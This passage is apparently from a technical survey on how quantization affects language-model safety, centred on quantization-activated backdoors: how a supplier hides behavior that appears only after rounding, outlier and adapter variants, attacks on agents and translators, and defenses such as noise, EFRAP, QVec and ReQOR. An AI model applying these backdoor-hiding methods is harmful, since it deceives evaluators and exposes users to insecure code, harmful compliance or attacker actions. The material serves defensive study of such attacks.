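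They also recognized that an attack may fail on a quantized network even though a harmful image exists. Many attacks use the network's gradients, which indicate how to alter each pixel to make a mistake more likely. Rounding removes this guidance, just as it does in training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recently published defenses of various kinds. Seven depended on hiding gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One technique treated an operation without a useful derivative as if it had one, much as the straight-through estimator does in quantization-aware training. An attacker can also prepare the image on a full-precision copy of the network and try it on the quantized one.

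Rounding can enlarge a disturbance. With steps of 0.2, an attacker who moves an activation from 0.69 to 0.71 changes its rounded value from 0.6 to 0.8, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.2. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that ordinary quantized networks were easier to fool because such errors grew from layer to layer. They trained networks to limit this growth and reported better robustness than at full precision. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) rescaled the network's outputs to restore useful gradients without changing its predictions, and their attacks then succeeded almost every time.

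Later results are still mixed. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of quantized image classifiers, found that they resisted adversarial images better than the unquantized models but handled ordinary problems such as noise and blur worse. Measured resistance to adversarial images depends on how well the attacks suit quantized networks, so it is weak evidence that quantization is a defense.

Weight-only quantization, the usual choice for language models, leaves gradients available because the arithmetic stays in floating point. Agnihotri and colleagues used these gradients to search for a string of 20 tokens that, added to a harmful request, would make the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. On 426 new requests, the string raised the INT4 model's compliance from 44.1% to 46.2% and lowered the original's from 35.9% to 32.6%. The attack was weak, but someone who tested the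 string only on the original would have concluded that it made the model safer.

### Preserving safety during quantization

One remedy is to leave the most important weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by its estimated effect on the model's responses to harmful requests and preference for stereotypes, minus its effect on general text. They keep the 60% of weights with the highest scores in 16 bits and quantize the rest with AWQ. This lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B carried out from 9.0% with ordinary AWQ to 7.3%.

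This protection uses up most of the memory saving. With 60% of the weights in 16 bits and 40% in 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, not counting scales or a record of which weights are in 16 bits. The 8-billion-weight model takes up at least 11.2 GB instead of about 4 GB. Keeping only 20% of the weights in 16 bits reduces this to 6.4 GB. The share of harmful answers was no higher, at 6.7%, but the SafetyBench score fell from 75.7% to 73.8%. Scattered 16-bit weights would probably also need special kernels to run quickly.

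The method also had a surprisingly large effect in other languages. In Korean, it raised the share of safe answers to 66.1%, compared with 15.2% for the unquantized model. Leaving weights unrounded should only bring a model closer to the original, so preserving those weights cannot fully explain the result.

Chen and colleagues instead retrain the quantized model briefly. For each prompt, their method treats the original model's answer as better than the quantized model's, then adjusts the weights that matter most for safety. This cut the share of harmful requests that a 4-bit Llama 2 7B carried out from 42.2% to 1.8%, using 1.2 hours of GPU time. Training on the same kind of comparison without selecting weights worked about as well but took 3.8 hours for a QLoRA model, so the selection mainly saves time. Fine-tuning probably caused much of the damage that the method repaired.

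Developers can also include safety in the goal of quantization. Wee and colleagues compare the quantized model's word probabilities with those of the full-precision model before and after instruction and safety training. Their method moves the quantized model toward the trained version and away from the earlier one, concentrating on the words where those two versions differ most. Quantizing Llama 2 7B this way took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the standard procedure, and the method does not slow down the resulting model.

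The gains were modest. With 4-bit weights and activations, the SafetyBench score rose from 57.5 to 60.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 48.9 to 49.7 for Llama 2 7B and from 66.5 to 66.8 for Qwen2 7B. The largest gain may be partly luck, because 60.1 was the best result among the method's settings, and the others scored between 57.0 and 59.7.

*Q-realign* by Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) uses quantization to repair a model that fine-tuning has made less safe. The method first learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by the activations they produce in the original model. It then chooses scales and clipping limits that preserve the activations for harmless requests and push those for harmful requests further away. Across fine-tuning sets with different amounts of harmful material, the average share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell only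 from 47.9% to 47.2%. The repair took less than 40 minutes on a gaming GPU. These results are for 8-bit models and do not show that the method works at 4 bits.

Developers can also strengthen safety training before anyone quantizes the model. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B another 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which reduced the share of harmful requests its 4-bit version carried out from 21.0% to 9.0%. They then nudged the weights in random directions, measured the effect on safety and moved the weights in whichever direction helped. This lowered the share to 6.7% when they adjusted all layers, but left it at 9.0% when they adjusted only the layers they had identified as most sensitive. The second stage added 152 seconds to about 19 minutes of training. The larger drawback was that the ordinary safety training raised the unquantized model's perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

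## Backdoors activated by quantization

A *quantization-activated backdoor* is hidden behavior that stays dormant at full precision and becomes active when somebody quantizes the model. Safety drift is accidental, but someone who controls the original weights can plant a backdoor by choosing which behavior rounding will change.

An ordinary backdoor depends on the input. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to give a particular answer whenever a small white square, called the *trigger*, appears in the corner of a picture. This backdoor is active in the published weights, so anyone who tried the square would see it work. With a quantization-activated backdoor, even someone who knew which input to try would get a normal answer from the full-precision model.

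Some attacks need both a quantized model and a trigger in the input. Most attacks on language models need only quantization, so the quantized model misbehaves on ordinary requests.

### The supplier, the converter and the user

The malicious party is the supplier, who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it at full precision on a model hub, preferably with benchmark scores good enough to attract downloads. The converter is honest and quantizes the model with standard software. The user then runs the quantized model.

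The person who converts a model is often the person who uses it, as when someone loads a model in NF4 by changing one setting. With GGUF files, they are usually different people, because volunteers and companies make most of the conversions.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) sets out the assumptions that most later papers adopt. The supplier can study the quantization software but cannot change it. After uploading the model, the supplier cannot control whether anyone quantizes it or which format they choose. Users and reviewers may test the full-precision model carefully, but they don't repeat the tests on the quantized one.

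An honest converter makes the attack harder to trace. If a user complains and someone rebuilds the quantized file from the published weights, the two files will match because the conversion was correct. If the converter is well known, users may also trust the model more than its supplier deserves.

*ReQOR* (2026), a paper about defending against these backdoors, considers three kinds of harm. The quantized model may insert the attacker's content into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or carry out harmful requests that the original model refuses. Other experiments have produced insecure code, false translations and unauthorized actions by AI agents.

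### How the behavior stays hidden

The attack works because many full-precision models round to the same quantized model. The supplier looks for a full-precision model that behaves well but rounds to a backdoored one.

The supplier first trains a model that misbehaves both before and after quantization. Each weight can vary within a range and still quantize to the same code. The supplier then trains the bad behavior out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range, so the quantized version doesn't change and still misbehaves.

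The ranges aren't guaranteed to be wide enough for this, but they were in every language model Egashira and colleagues attacked. To test whether the ranges preserved the bad behavior, they retrained a small programming model, StarCoder-1b, without keeping its weights in range. This removed the bad behavior from the quantized versions too. When they kept the weights in range, the full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53 percentage points more often than any of its quantized versions.

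Attackers have more room to alter some models than others, because larger weights lead to larger scales and therefore to wider ranges. The average range was 0.00075 in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 0.00044 in StarCoder-1b. The largest gap in secure code between the full-precision and quantized versions was 80 points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1b. Phi-2's larger gap is expected given its wider ranges, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

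8-bit formats are not necessarily safer than 4-bit ones. Their finer steps give the supplier less room to hide the behavior, but if the supplier succeeds, the 8-bit version is identical to the 8-bit version of the fully malicious model and can be just as harmful.

### Origins in image classifiers

Three papers from 2021 demonstrated the idea on image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) first retrained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so that it would fail after quantization. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% at 32 bits to 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. A clean ResNet18 scored 93.6% at both precisions and 84.7% at 4 bits.

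The collapse to 10% required deliberate training. When random noise was added to 40 classifiers to test whether careless changes could have the same effect, quantization lowered their accuracy by at most about 10 points. Quantization also changed the success rate of 40 ordinary backdoors by only about 10 points on average.

A user would soon notice a classifier that only guesses, so narrower damage is more dangerous. In another experiment, ResNet18 recognized 98.9% of the pictures in one chosen class at 32 bits and none of them at 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92%. Losing that class lowered overall accuracy by 9 percentage points, which a careful user might investigate. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

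In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues attacked the software that developers used to put models on phones and small devices. Their main target, TensorFlow Lite (the predecessor of LiteRT), was on more than 4 billion mobile devices by 2020. They also attacked a test release of PyTorch Mobile.

These backdoors needed both quantization and a trigger in the image. At 32-bit precision, the classifiers gave normal answers even when the trigger was present. After standard conversion to INT8, they gave the attacker's chosen answer for almost every image with the trigger and still classified other images normally. The attack worked on three classifier architectures and three image datasets, including one of traffic signs.

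Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google. The TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting its software could not prevent the attack, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general.

Pan and colleagues considered people who download networks that a third party has already quantized. They also built a backdoor that ordinary quantization activates. The trigger has no effect in the supplier's full-precision network, so even a victim who traced the problem back to that network would find it hard to prove who was responsible.

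### Language models

A language model can do harm in many more ways than an image classifier, which can only give wrong labels. Egashira and colleagues tried three: writing insecure code, refusing ordinary requests and advertising McDonald's. They designed each attacked model to misbehave when quantized with LLM.int8() or either of two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4.

| Model | Behavior measured | Full precision | LLM.int8() | NF4 | FP4 |
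|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | Writes secure code | 82.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Phi-2 | Writes secure code | 98.0% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-2b | Refuses ordinary requests | 0.7% | 25.9% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-2b | Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.5% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mentions McDonald's | 0.3% | 72.3% | 51.2% | 46.7% |

Before the attack, StarCoder-3b wrote secure code 70.5% of the time and scored 20.2% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. At full precision, the attacked version did better on both, scoring 23.6% on HumanEval, so it looked like an improvement. When quantized with LLM.int8(), it wrote secure code only 2.8% of the time but still scored 19.8% on HumanEval, so someone who checked only whether its programs worked would have noticed little.

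The secure-code rates cover only the four kinds of Python security flaw that the attack trained the model to produce, so they don't measure how secure the model's code is in general.

The attack worked on Phi-3-mini even though the model had been through safety training. This is only weak evidence that safety training fails to protect against such attacks, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and has little to do with brand names. Later experiments on refusals tested this more directly.

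The attack step that trains the bad behavior out of the full-precision StarCoder-1b took 1 hour and 24 minutes, only 18 minutes longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why complicated formats were not protected

With LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, the supplier can fix the scale by leaving the largest weight in each group unchanged, then calculate the exact range within which each of the other weights can move without changing its code. With GGUF's k-quants, the search for the scale depends on every weight in a block, so moving one weight can change its neighbors' codes, and calculating an exact range for each weight is impractical.

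Egashira and colleagues got around this unintended obstacle in their 2025 attack on GGUF, which showed that a supplier doesn't need exact ranges. They estimated narrower ranges from the rounding error of each weight. A weight that stays within its estimated range usually keeps its code. In one check, about 80% of the codes stayed the same, and the bad behavior survived the changes to the rest.

The attack was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with nine k-quant types, from Q2_K to Q6_K. A single full-precision model could carry a backdoor that any of the nine would activate. The backdoored model wrote secure code 100% of the time at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the original Llama, but only between 11% and 44% of the time after quantization. In the advertising test, quantization raised the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's from 0.9% to between 24% and 86%. Quantization also raised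 the refusal rate for ordinary requests from 1.6% to between 21% and 32%.

Higher precision did not help much here either. When the attack targeted only the 6-bit format, the secure-code rate fell from 100% to 19%.

The same paper also tests safety training more directly. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 10.3% of the time against the original Llama 3.2 3B, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. None succeeded against the attacked version at full precision, which made it look safer than the original, but 75.0% succeeded once it was quantized to Q4_K_M.

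#### Outlier weights

GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data, so the quantized values they produce depend on sample inputs that the supplier hasn't seen. When Egashira and colleagues targeted GPTQ with their method, the secure-code rate of a small Qwen model fell from 96.0% to 42.6%. The advertising attack hardly worked, and McDonald's appeared in only 1.1% of answers.

Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Widening the Gap*, attacked these methods more reliably by putting very large weights, or *outliers*, into chosen blocks. In the earlier example of 0.62, −0.28, 0.09 and −1.40, if the supplier changes −1.40 to −14, the scale rises from 0.2 to 2 and the other three weights round to zero.

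The supplier can therefore predict, without knowing the exact codes, which weights will disappear. A full-precision model can depend on those weights for its good behavior, which it then loses when quantization removes them. Zhan and colleagues report high success rates in three attack scenarios against GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, which also use calibration data. They say earlier attacks on such methods consistently failed, which is a little too strong given the GPTQ result for insecure code.

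### Stronger attacks and new targets

Later work has also made attacks on simple formats more effective. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to maximize the difference between good and bad answers, instead of training on each kind separately. Its best success rates were 97.7% for harmful requests, 92.4% for advertising and 86.0% for refusing ordinary requests. The largest improvements over earlier methods were 19, 51 and 45 percentage points. The models had between 1 and 3 billion weights, according to a summary by Promptfoo, which sells AI security tests.

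#### Translations that swap friend and enemy

Dardini and colleagues gave a general proof that models with the same quantized version can behave differently, and also built an attack on military translation. They trained two translation models, Meta's NLLB-200 and M2M100, to swap words such as "ally" and "enemy" when translating from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the tested terms. After quantization to NF4, NLLB-200 swapped 82% of them and M2M100 swapped 85%. With LLM.int8(), they swapped 56% and 83%, respectively.

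This attack was easier to notice than the ones on code. NLLB-200's score on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality, fell from 22.9 to about 17 when the model was quantized. The attack also lowered the full-precision models' scores by 5 to 6 points. The test messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, which probably made the swaps easier to learn than they would be in real radio traffic.

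In a second experiment, they trained two small language models so that quantization would give their summaries of political news a right-wing slant. A separate classifier detected a shift of up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores only compare each model with its full-precision version, so they don't show whether that version was neutral.

#### Agents and adapters

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) describes an attack on AI agents that use software tools. The agents showed no malicious behavior in tests at full precision. After quantization, a trigger in the input made them take the attacker's action in 76% to 100% of cases, counting only the results from the most vulnerable of three formats for each model and task.

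All these attacks require the user to download a whole model from the malicious supplier. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only a malicious *LoRA adapter*, a small file of extra weights that prepares a model for a particular task. Many users combine such adapters with a well-known model. In this attack, the user quantizes the trusted model but leaves the adapter at full precision, and the adapter reacts to the model's rounding errors.

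One malicious adapter was supposed to make Llama 3.1 8B label requests as safe or unsafe. At full precision, it wrongly labeled 7.3% of the requests in a forbidden category as safe, the same share as a harmless adapter. After quantization to NF4, the malicious adapter labeled 70.7% of them as safe and the harmless one 7.7%. An adapter with an ordinary backdoor labeled 94% as safe at full precision, so a simple test would have caught it.

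Two other malicious adapters were more reliable. One labeled negative financial news as neutral in at least 94% of cases across five quantization methods, and the other called the wrong software function in at least 88%. Under one method, the second adapter also called the attacker's function in 14% of the cases the attack was not meant to affect. Choosing a reputable base model is therefore not enough if the adapter comes from someone else.

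### Must the attacker guess the format?

A supplier who publishes a model on a hub usually doesn't know which format each user will choose, but can prepare for several at once by keeping every weight in a range that works for all of them. These shared ranges are narrower, which weakens the attack. In the GGUF experiments, the attack was still serious when it targeted all nine formats, with a secure-code rate of 36% in Q4_K_M, compared with 20% when it targeted only that format.

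The S, M and L versions of the k-quants are all built from the same five basic types, so an attack that covers those five should also work on files that mix them in an unusual way. An importance matrix is a greater obstacle because it changes how llama.cpp chooses the codes. The 2025 attack was designed on the assumption that the converter would not use one.

If the supplier prepares for one format and the user chooses another, the results vary widely. Dardini and colleagues prepared models for INT8 and then quantized them in other ways. Li and colleagues did something similar with adapters prepared only for NF4.

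| Attacked model | Prepared for | Success in that format | Success in other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | INT8 | 84% | NF4 46%, FP4 5% |
| M2M100 | INT8 | 86% | NF4 5%, FP4 6% |
| Three adapters | NF4 | 92% to 100% | At most 43% in four others |

NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, so the number of bits does not explain these results. M2M100 is also not generally resistant to NF4, because it swapped 85% of the terms under NF4 in the main experiment.

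To hide the bad behavior from an INT8 user, the supplier can move each weight by less than one 8-bit step. The larger steps of a 4-bit format should erase most of these small corrections and bring the behavior back, just as they bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget. But coarse rounding can also damage the behavior itself. The NF4 version of M2M100 may have swapped so few terms partly because it could barely translate. Its BLEU score in this experiment was only 8.6, compared with 35.4 for NLLB-200.

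The political models show that a summary figure can overstate transfer. On the scale used here, 1 is neutral and higher numbers indicate the slant the attacker wanted. Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.29 in INT8 and 0.88 in NF4. The ratio of these scores, 68%, could be misread as the share of the effect that remained, but the NF4 version leaned slightly the other way. The attack also failed in NF4 in the other political model.

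An attack's success also depends on the rounding procedure. In a small test, Liu and Yan found that their attack on agents succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ and never with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately, so the supplier can still predict its code. GPTQ's error correction can make a small change in one place alter many codes elsewhere. The outlier attack avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on exact codes.

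Hong and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, an attack designed for quantization with a separate scale for each channel also worked when each layer used a single scale. It also worked against several methods that remove outliers, but a method that estimates how much each change in the weights affects the network's error was more resistant.

Malicious adapters can cover more formats. Li and colleagues trained each adapter on five quantization methods, and one adapter worked with all five. They report that it also worked with settings left out of training, such as different group sizes and calibration samples. The supplier still has to guess which methods people use, but not their exact settings.

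A contractor who builds a system for an army or a company may know exactly which quantization format it will use. Public information can also help an attacker predict the format, since NF4 is a standard option in Hugging Face's software and Q4_K_M is a common choice for GGUF.

### Does later fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Many people fine-tune a downloaded model before using it. Hong and colleagues found that retraining all the layers of an image classifier removed the effects of their attack, but that the effects survived the common shortcut of retraining only the last layer for a new task.

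Whether fine-tuning disrupts a backdoor should depend on how far it moves the weights. Coarse 4-bit rounding can erase the small changes made by light fine-tuning, just as it erases unlearning, and then the backdoor will probably survive. Small changes are more likely to survive 8-bit rounding, so fine-tuning should be more likely to disrupt a backdoor that an 8-bit format activates.

The control experiment on StarCoder-1b shows that fine-tuning can remove such a backdoor from a language model. But that training used examples of secure code that targeted the flaws the attack had introduced. A user who doesn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose those examples.

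Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, designed an attack to survive fine-tuning. They report that their quantized models remained vulnerable to harmful requests after further fine-tuning, while the full-precision versions kept their safety training.

Fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove these backdoors, though it may remove some by chance. Liu and Yan also point out that if someone repairs a model at full precision and then quantizes it again, the rounding can undo the repair. Researchers have hardly studied how often this happens in language models.

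### Do small models represent those in use?

Among the experiments that report model sizes, the largest language model has 9 billion weights. Many are much smaller, including the translation models, which have 1.2 and 1.3 billion. These sizes are realistic for phones, laptops and small devices, where quantization is most common. The experiments are weaker evidence about the models with 30 billion weights or more that people run on workstations and servers.

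Limited computing power explains at least part of this gap. Egashira and colleagues left out models with 70 billion weights for this reason. Song and colleagues have since shown how to divide the training among eight GPUs, which removes one obstacle to attacking larger models.

The existing results give no sign that larger models resist the attack. With LLM.int8(), the secure-code rate fell by 56 points for StarCoder-1b, 80 for StarCoder-3b and 64 for StarCoder-7b. Among the agents, Hammer chose the attacker's tool in 82% of cases with 1.5 billion weights, 100% with 3 billion and 92% with 7 billion. The mechanism doesn't obviously depend on size either, because it relies on the width of the ranges, and a larger model gives the supplier more weights to adjust. But these experiments haven't confirmed this reasoning on a large model.

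Some of the largest open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Moonshot's recent Kimi models, are also less exposed because they come in low precision, so people can test the same weights that they run. The attack needs a full-precision version in which the backdoor is inactive. A malicious supplier could still create one by expanding the weights to 16 bits, fine-tuning them and publishing the result for others to quantize.

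None of the results above are for MXFP4 or NVFP4, the newer formats that the latest chips run fastest. Both calculate a scale for each block from its largest value, much as NF4 does, so a supplier should be able to work out the ranges in the same way. There is no clear reason to expect these formats to be safer under the basic rounding rules, but the more elaborate procedures that converters use to improve accuracy could make the codes harder to predict.

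## Detecting and removing these backdoors

The simplest defense is to run the safety and security tests on the quantized model. The backdoor is active there, so a test of the relevant behavior will reveal it. Dardini and colleagues argue that certification must therefore cover the exact version that will run. Repeating a secure-code test after quantization would have exposed the attacked StarCoder-3b, and repeating a labeling test would have caught the malicious adapter from Li, Zhu and colleagues.

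### What such a test misses

The tester has to think of the right behavior to test for, and general benchmarks seldom reveal a backdoor. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026), an attacked Gemma-2B mentioned McDonald's in 92.9% of its answers after quantization with LLM.int8(), but its MMLU score was 39.3, compared with 39.0 at full precision.

Anyone who read a few of those answers would notice the advertising, but other planted behavior looks like an ordinary weakness of the model. Dardini and colleagues chose translation into Ukrainian partly because errors are harder to notice in a language with little training data. A user who finds "ally" where the original had "enemy" may blame a poor translation.

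Tests can also miss rare behavior. If a backdoor affects one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 150 prompts has about a 14% chance of including an affected one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 prompts. If the backdoor needs a secret trigger in the input, ordinary prompts may never activate it.

A tester could instead look for large differences between the model's answers before and after quantization, without guessing what the attacker planted. But harmless quantization changes many answers too, so the tester needs to know how much change is normal. *ReQOR* reports that quantization altered the internal activations of backdoored models more than those of clean ones. That comparison used a clean copy of each model, which a defender may not have. For a fine-tuned version of a well-known model, the public original might serve as a rough baseline, but the paper doesn't test this.

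### Standard detectors on quantized models

Researchers have built many detectors for ordinary backdoors, mostly in image classifiers. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five of them on two ResNet18 classifiers, one for CIFAR10 and one for German traffic signs. Each classifier had an ordinary backdoor, which a small white square triggered at every precision.

Only one detector, Neural Cleanse, found the backdoors at full precision. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every image to that class, and it flags any class that needs an unusually small change. In the CIFAR10 classifier, the attacker's target class needed a change of size 215.6, while the median across classes was 282.1.

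| Classifier and precision | Accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse | Other four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Found | Missed |
| CIFAR10, 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed | Missed |
| CIFAR10, 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed | Missed |
| Traffic signs, 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Found | Missed |
| Traffic signs, 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed | Missed |
| Traffic signs, 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Found | Missed |

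Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization defeated all five detectors, but four of them had already failed at 32 bits. The evidence for this conclusion therefore comes from one detector and two classifiers.

Defenders might get better results by expanding an 8-bit model's weights to floating point and scanning that copy. On the 8-bit CIFAR10 classifier, Neural Cleanse estimated the same trigger size, 27.9, for every class, which suggests that its search had no useful gradients to follow. The 4-bit test restored the rounded weights to 32-bit numbers before computing, and the detector still worked on traffic signs. It failed on CIFAR10, but 4-bit rounding had badly damaged that classifier.

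Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantization. This makes sense for ordinary backdoors, but a quantization-activated one is dormant until the model is quantized. Neural Cleanse also looks for a trigger in the input, and most of the attacks on language models don't use one.

Methods for removing ordinary backdoors are also unreliable against these. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), applied several such methods to full-precision image classifiers and then quantized the classifiers to 8 bits. Fine-tuning on clean images cut the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack from 99.2% to 3.1%, but it lowered the success rate of Ma and colleagues' attack only from 99.1% to 99.0%. Another method cut the success rate of Ma and colleagues' attack to 6.6% but reduced the classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to 39.7%.

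### Repairing a model during conversion

Repair methods designed for quantization-activated backdoors start from the supplier's full-precision model, which still behaves well, and change how it is quantized. They assume that the quantization software is trustworthy. They also offer little protection against ordinary backdoors, as *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out.

#### Adding random noise

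The supplier has arranged the weights so that rounding produces a particular set of errors. A defender can disrupt this by adding a small random number to every weight before quantization. Many weights then round to different codes, which often removes the planted behavior. Random errors of this size usually leave the model's ordinary abilities intact.

The amount of noise matters. In StarCoder-1b, the supplier could move each weight within a range that averaged 0.00044 in width. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 pushes most weights out of their ranges, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 pushes out far fewer.

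No single amount of noise works for every model. Yang and colleagues tested noise against Hong and colleagues' attack on 8-bit ResNet18 classifiers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, noise of 0.001 cut attack success from 99.7% to 4.9%, but noise of 0.01 made the classifier unusable. On CIFAR10, attack success was still 65.3% with noise of 0.001 and 25.6% with noise of 0.01.

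#### Changing the rounding

EFRAP, the method in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, rounds some weights in the opposite direction from usual. It favors weights with large rounding errors, which the attacker could exploit most and which gain the least error when rounded the other way. With steps of 0.2, a weight of 0.69 normally rounds down to 0.6, an error of 0.09. Rounding it up to 0.8 increases the error only to 0.11, whereas rounding 0.61 up to 0.8 would increase its error from 0.01 to 0.19.

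On its own, changing the rounding this way reduced a 4-bit classifier's accuracy from 81.3% to 51.5%. EFRAP therefore also runs a small set of unlabeled images through each layer and penalizes rounding choices that change the layer's output. It sets the rounding one layer at a time, which took about seven minutes for a ResNet18 on a gaming GPU. With this penalty, the 4-bit classifier's accuracy was 85.2%, and attack success fell from 96.7% to 2.3%.

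EFRAP kept the attack success rate at or below 4.3% in all 12 of its main tests. Yang and colleagues found it less dependable. In one of their 8-bit tests, which used a different classifier, 47.5% of attacks still succeeded.

*Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (2024), by mostly the same team, observes that quantization shifts the activations of backdoor-related neurons even on harmless images, and corrects the activations layer by layer. Both methods were designed for image classifiers, which process each input once. A language model uses each token it generates as input for the next, so errors can accumulate.

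QuantGuard, from *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (2026), applies the idea of different rounding to language models. According to *ReQOR*, QuantGuard chooses the rounding directions by repeatedly adjusting them using gradients. The original study used 1,000 harmless examples.

#### Counteracting the shift in weights

QVec, the method of Yang and colleagues, borrows from *task arithmetic*, which treats the difference between two models' weights as a behavior that one can add or subtract. QVec quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weight a little in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

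corrected weight = w − α × (restored weight − w)

With steps of 0.2, a weight of 0.68 rounds to 0.6, a shift of −0.08. If α is 0.3, the corrected weight is 0.704, which rounds to 0.8. A weight of 0.62 becomes 0.626 and still rounds to 0.6.

On an evenly spaced grid, setting α to 0.3 changes the code of every weight whose rounding error exceeds about 0.38 of a step, which is about 23% of the weights if the errors are evenly spread. QVec therefore changes largely the same weights as EFRAP, but without checking the effect on each layer's output. FlipGuard, another method for language models, also modifies the weights with the largest errors.

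On Gemma-2B, QVec cut mentions of McDonald's to 0.07% in all three formats tested. It lowered the MMLU score from 39.3 to 38.2 with LLM.int8() and from 38.9 to 31.9 with NF4. Random noise stopped the NF4 attack equally well but lowered the score slightly more, to 30.7.

#### Restoring what quantization removed

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer's output. It works in four steps:

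1. The quantized model generates short answers to 50 harmless prompts.
2. At each layer, ReQOR feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of that layer and records the difference in output. Using the same input separates this layer's error from errors passed on by earlier layers.
3. It finds the directions in which these differences are largest, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
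4. It restores the full-precision output along those directions and leaves the rest quantized.

Suppose quantization lowers a layer's two outputs by 0.3 and 0.1 for one input and by 0.6 and 0.2 for another. Both changes are in the same direction, so one correction can repair both.

The correction is a pair of thin matrices, like those in a LoRA adapter. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, restoring 32 directions takes 32 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 131,072 extra numbers, about 3% of the layer's weight count.

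The choice of directions matters much more than the number restored. In one test, the undefended model showed the planted behavior 76.4% of the time. Restoring 32 random directions reduced the rate to 64.3%, while restoring the 32 largest reduced it to zero. In three representative tests, prompts about mathematics or programming worked as well as general ones.

ReQOR is closely related to methods that repair quantized models for accuracy alone. One of these, QERA, gives the same correction under certain conditions. When the two were compared using the same inputs from the quantized model, QERA also reduced attack success to zero. Someone who uses such a method to improve a converted model's quality may therefore remove some backdoors by accident.

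### How the methods compare

*ReQOR* compares these methods on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The models carried backdoors from three attacks, each with three kinds of behavior: advertising, refusing ordinary requests and carrying out harmful ones. Each of the 36 combinations has one result, averaged over INT8, NF4 and FP4. The table gives the worst of the 36 results for each method, and the range of changes in MMLU score across the four models. *ReQOR* separately tested the outlier attack from Zhan and colleagues.

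| Method | Highest attack success left | Change in MMLU, in points | Success of outlier attack | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0 | 68.2% | None |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 47.6% | +0.5 to +2.7 | No figure | None |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% | None |
| QVec | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% | None |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 | No figure | None |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% | None |
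| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% | 3% |
| ReQOR, all directions found | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% | 74% |

Against the three older attacks, noise of 0.001 was about as effective as ReQOR. QuantGuard failed badly in only one combination and left at most 3.8% in the others. ReQOR had the advantage against these attacks of improving every model's MMLU score. It also didn't harm clean models, which matters because a defender who can't tell which models are compromised would have to treat them all.

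The methods differ much more clearly against the outlier attack. If an outlier raises the step size from 0.2 to 2, a weight of 0.62 can only become 0 or 2, so neither rounding direction gives a value close to the original. QVec with α = 0.3 would move the weight to about 0.81, which still rounds to 0. ReQOR isn't limited to these steps because its correction is separate from the quantized weights.

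The full version of ReQOR increases the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 GiB to 4.90 GiB. The 32-bit originals take up 9.74 GiB, so they would take up about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. A user with enough memory for a repaired model could therefore run the 16-bit model instead, in which the backdoor is dormant. The 32-direction version is more useful because its models take up only 2.90 GiB.

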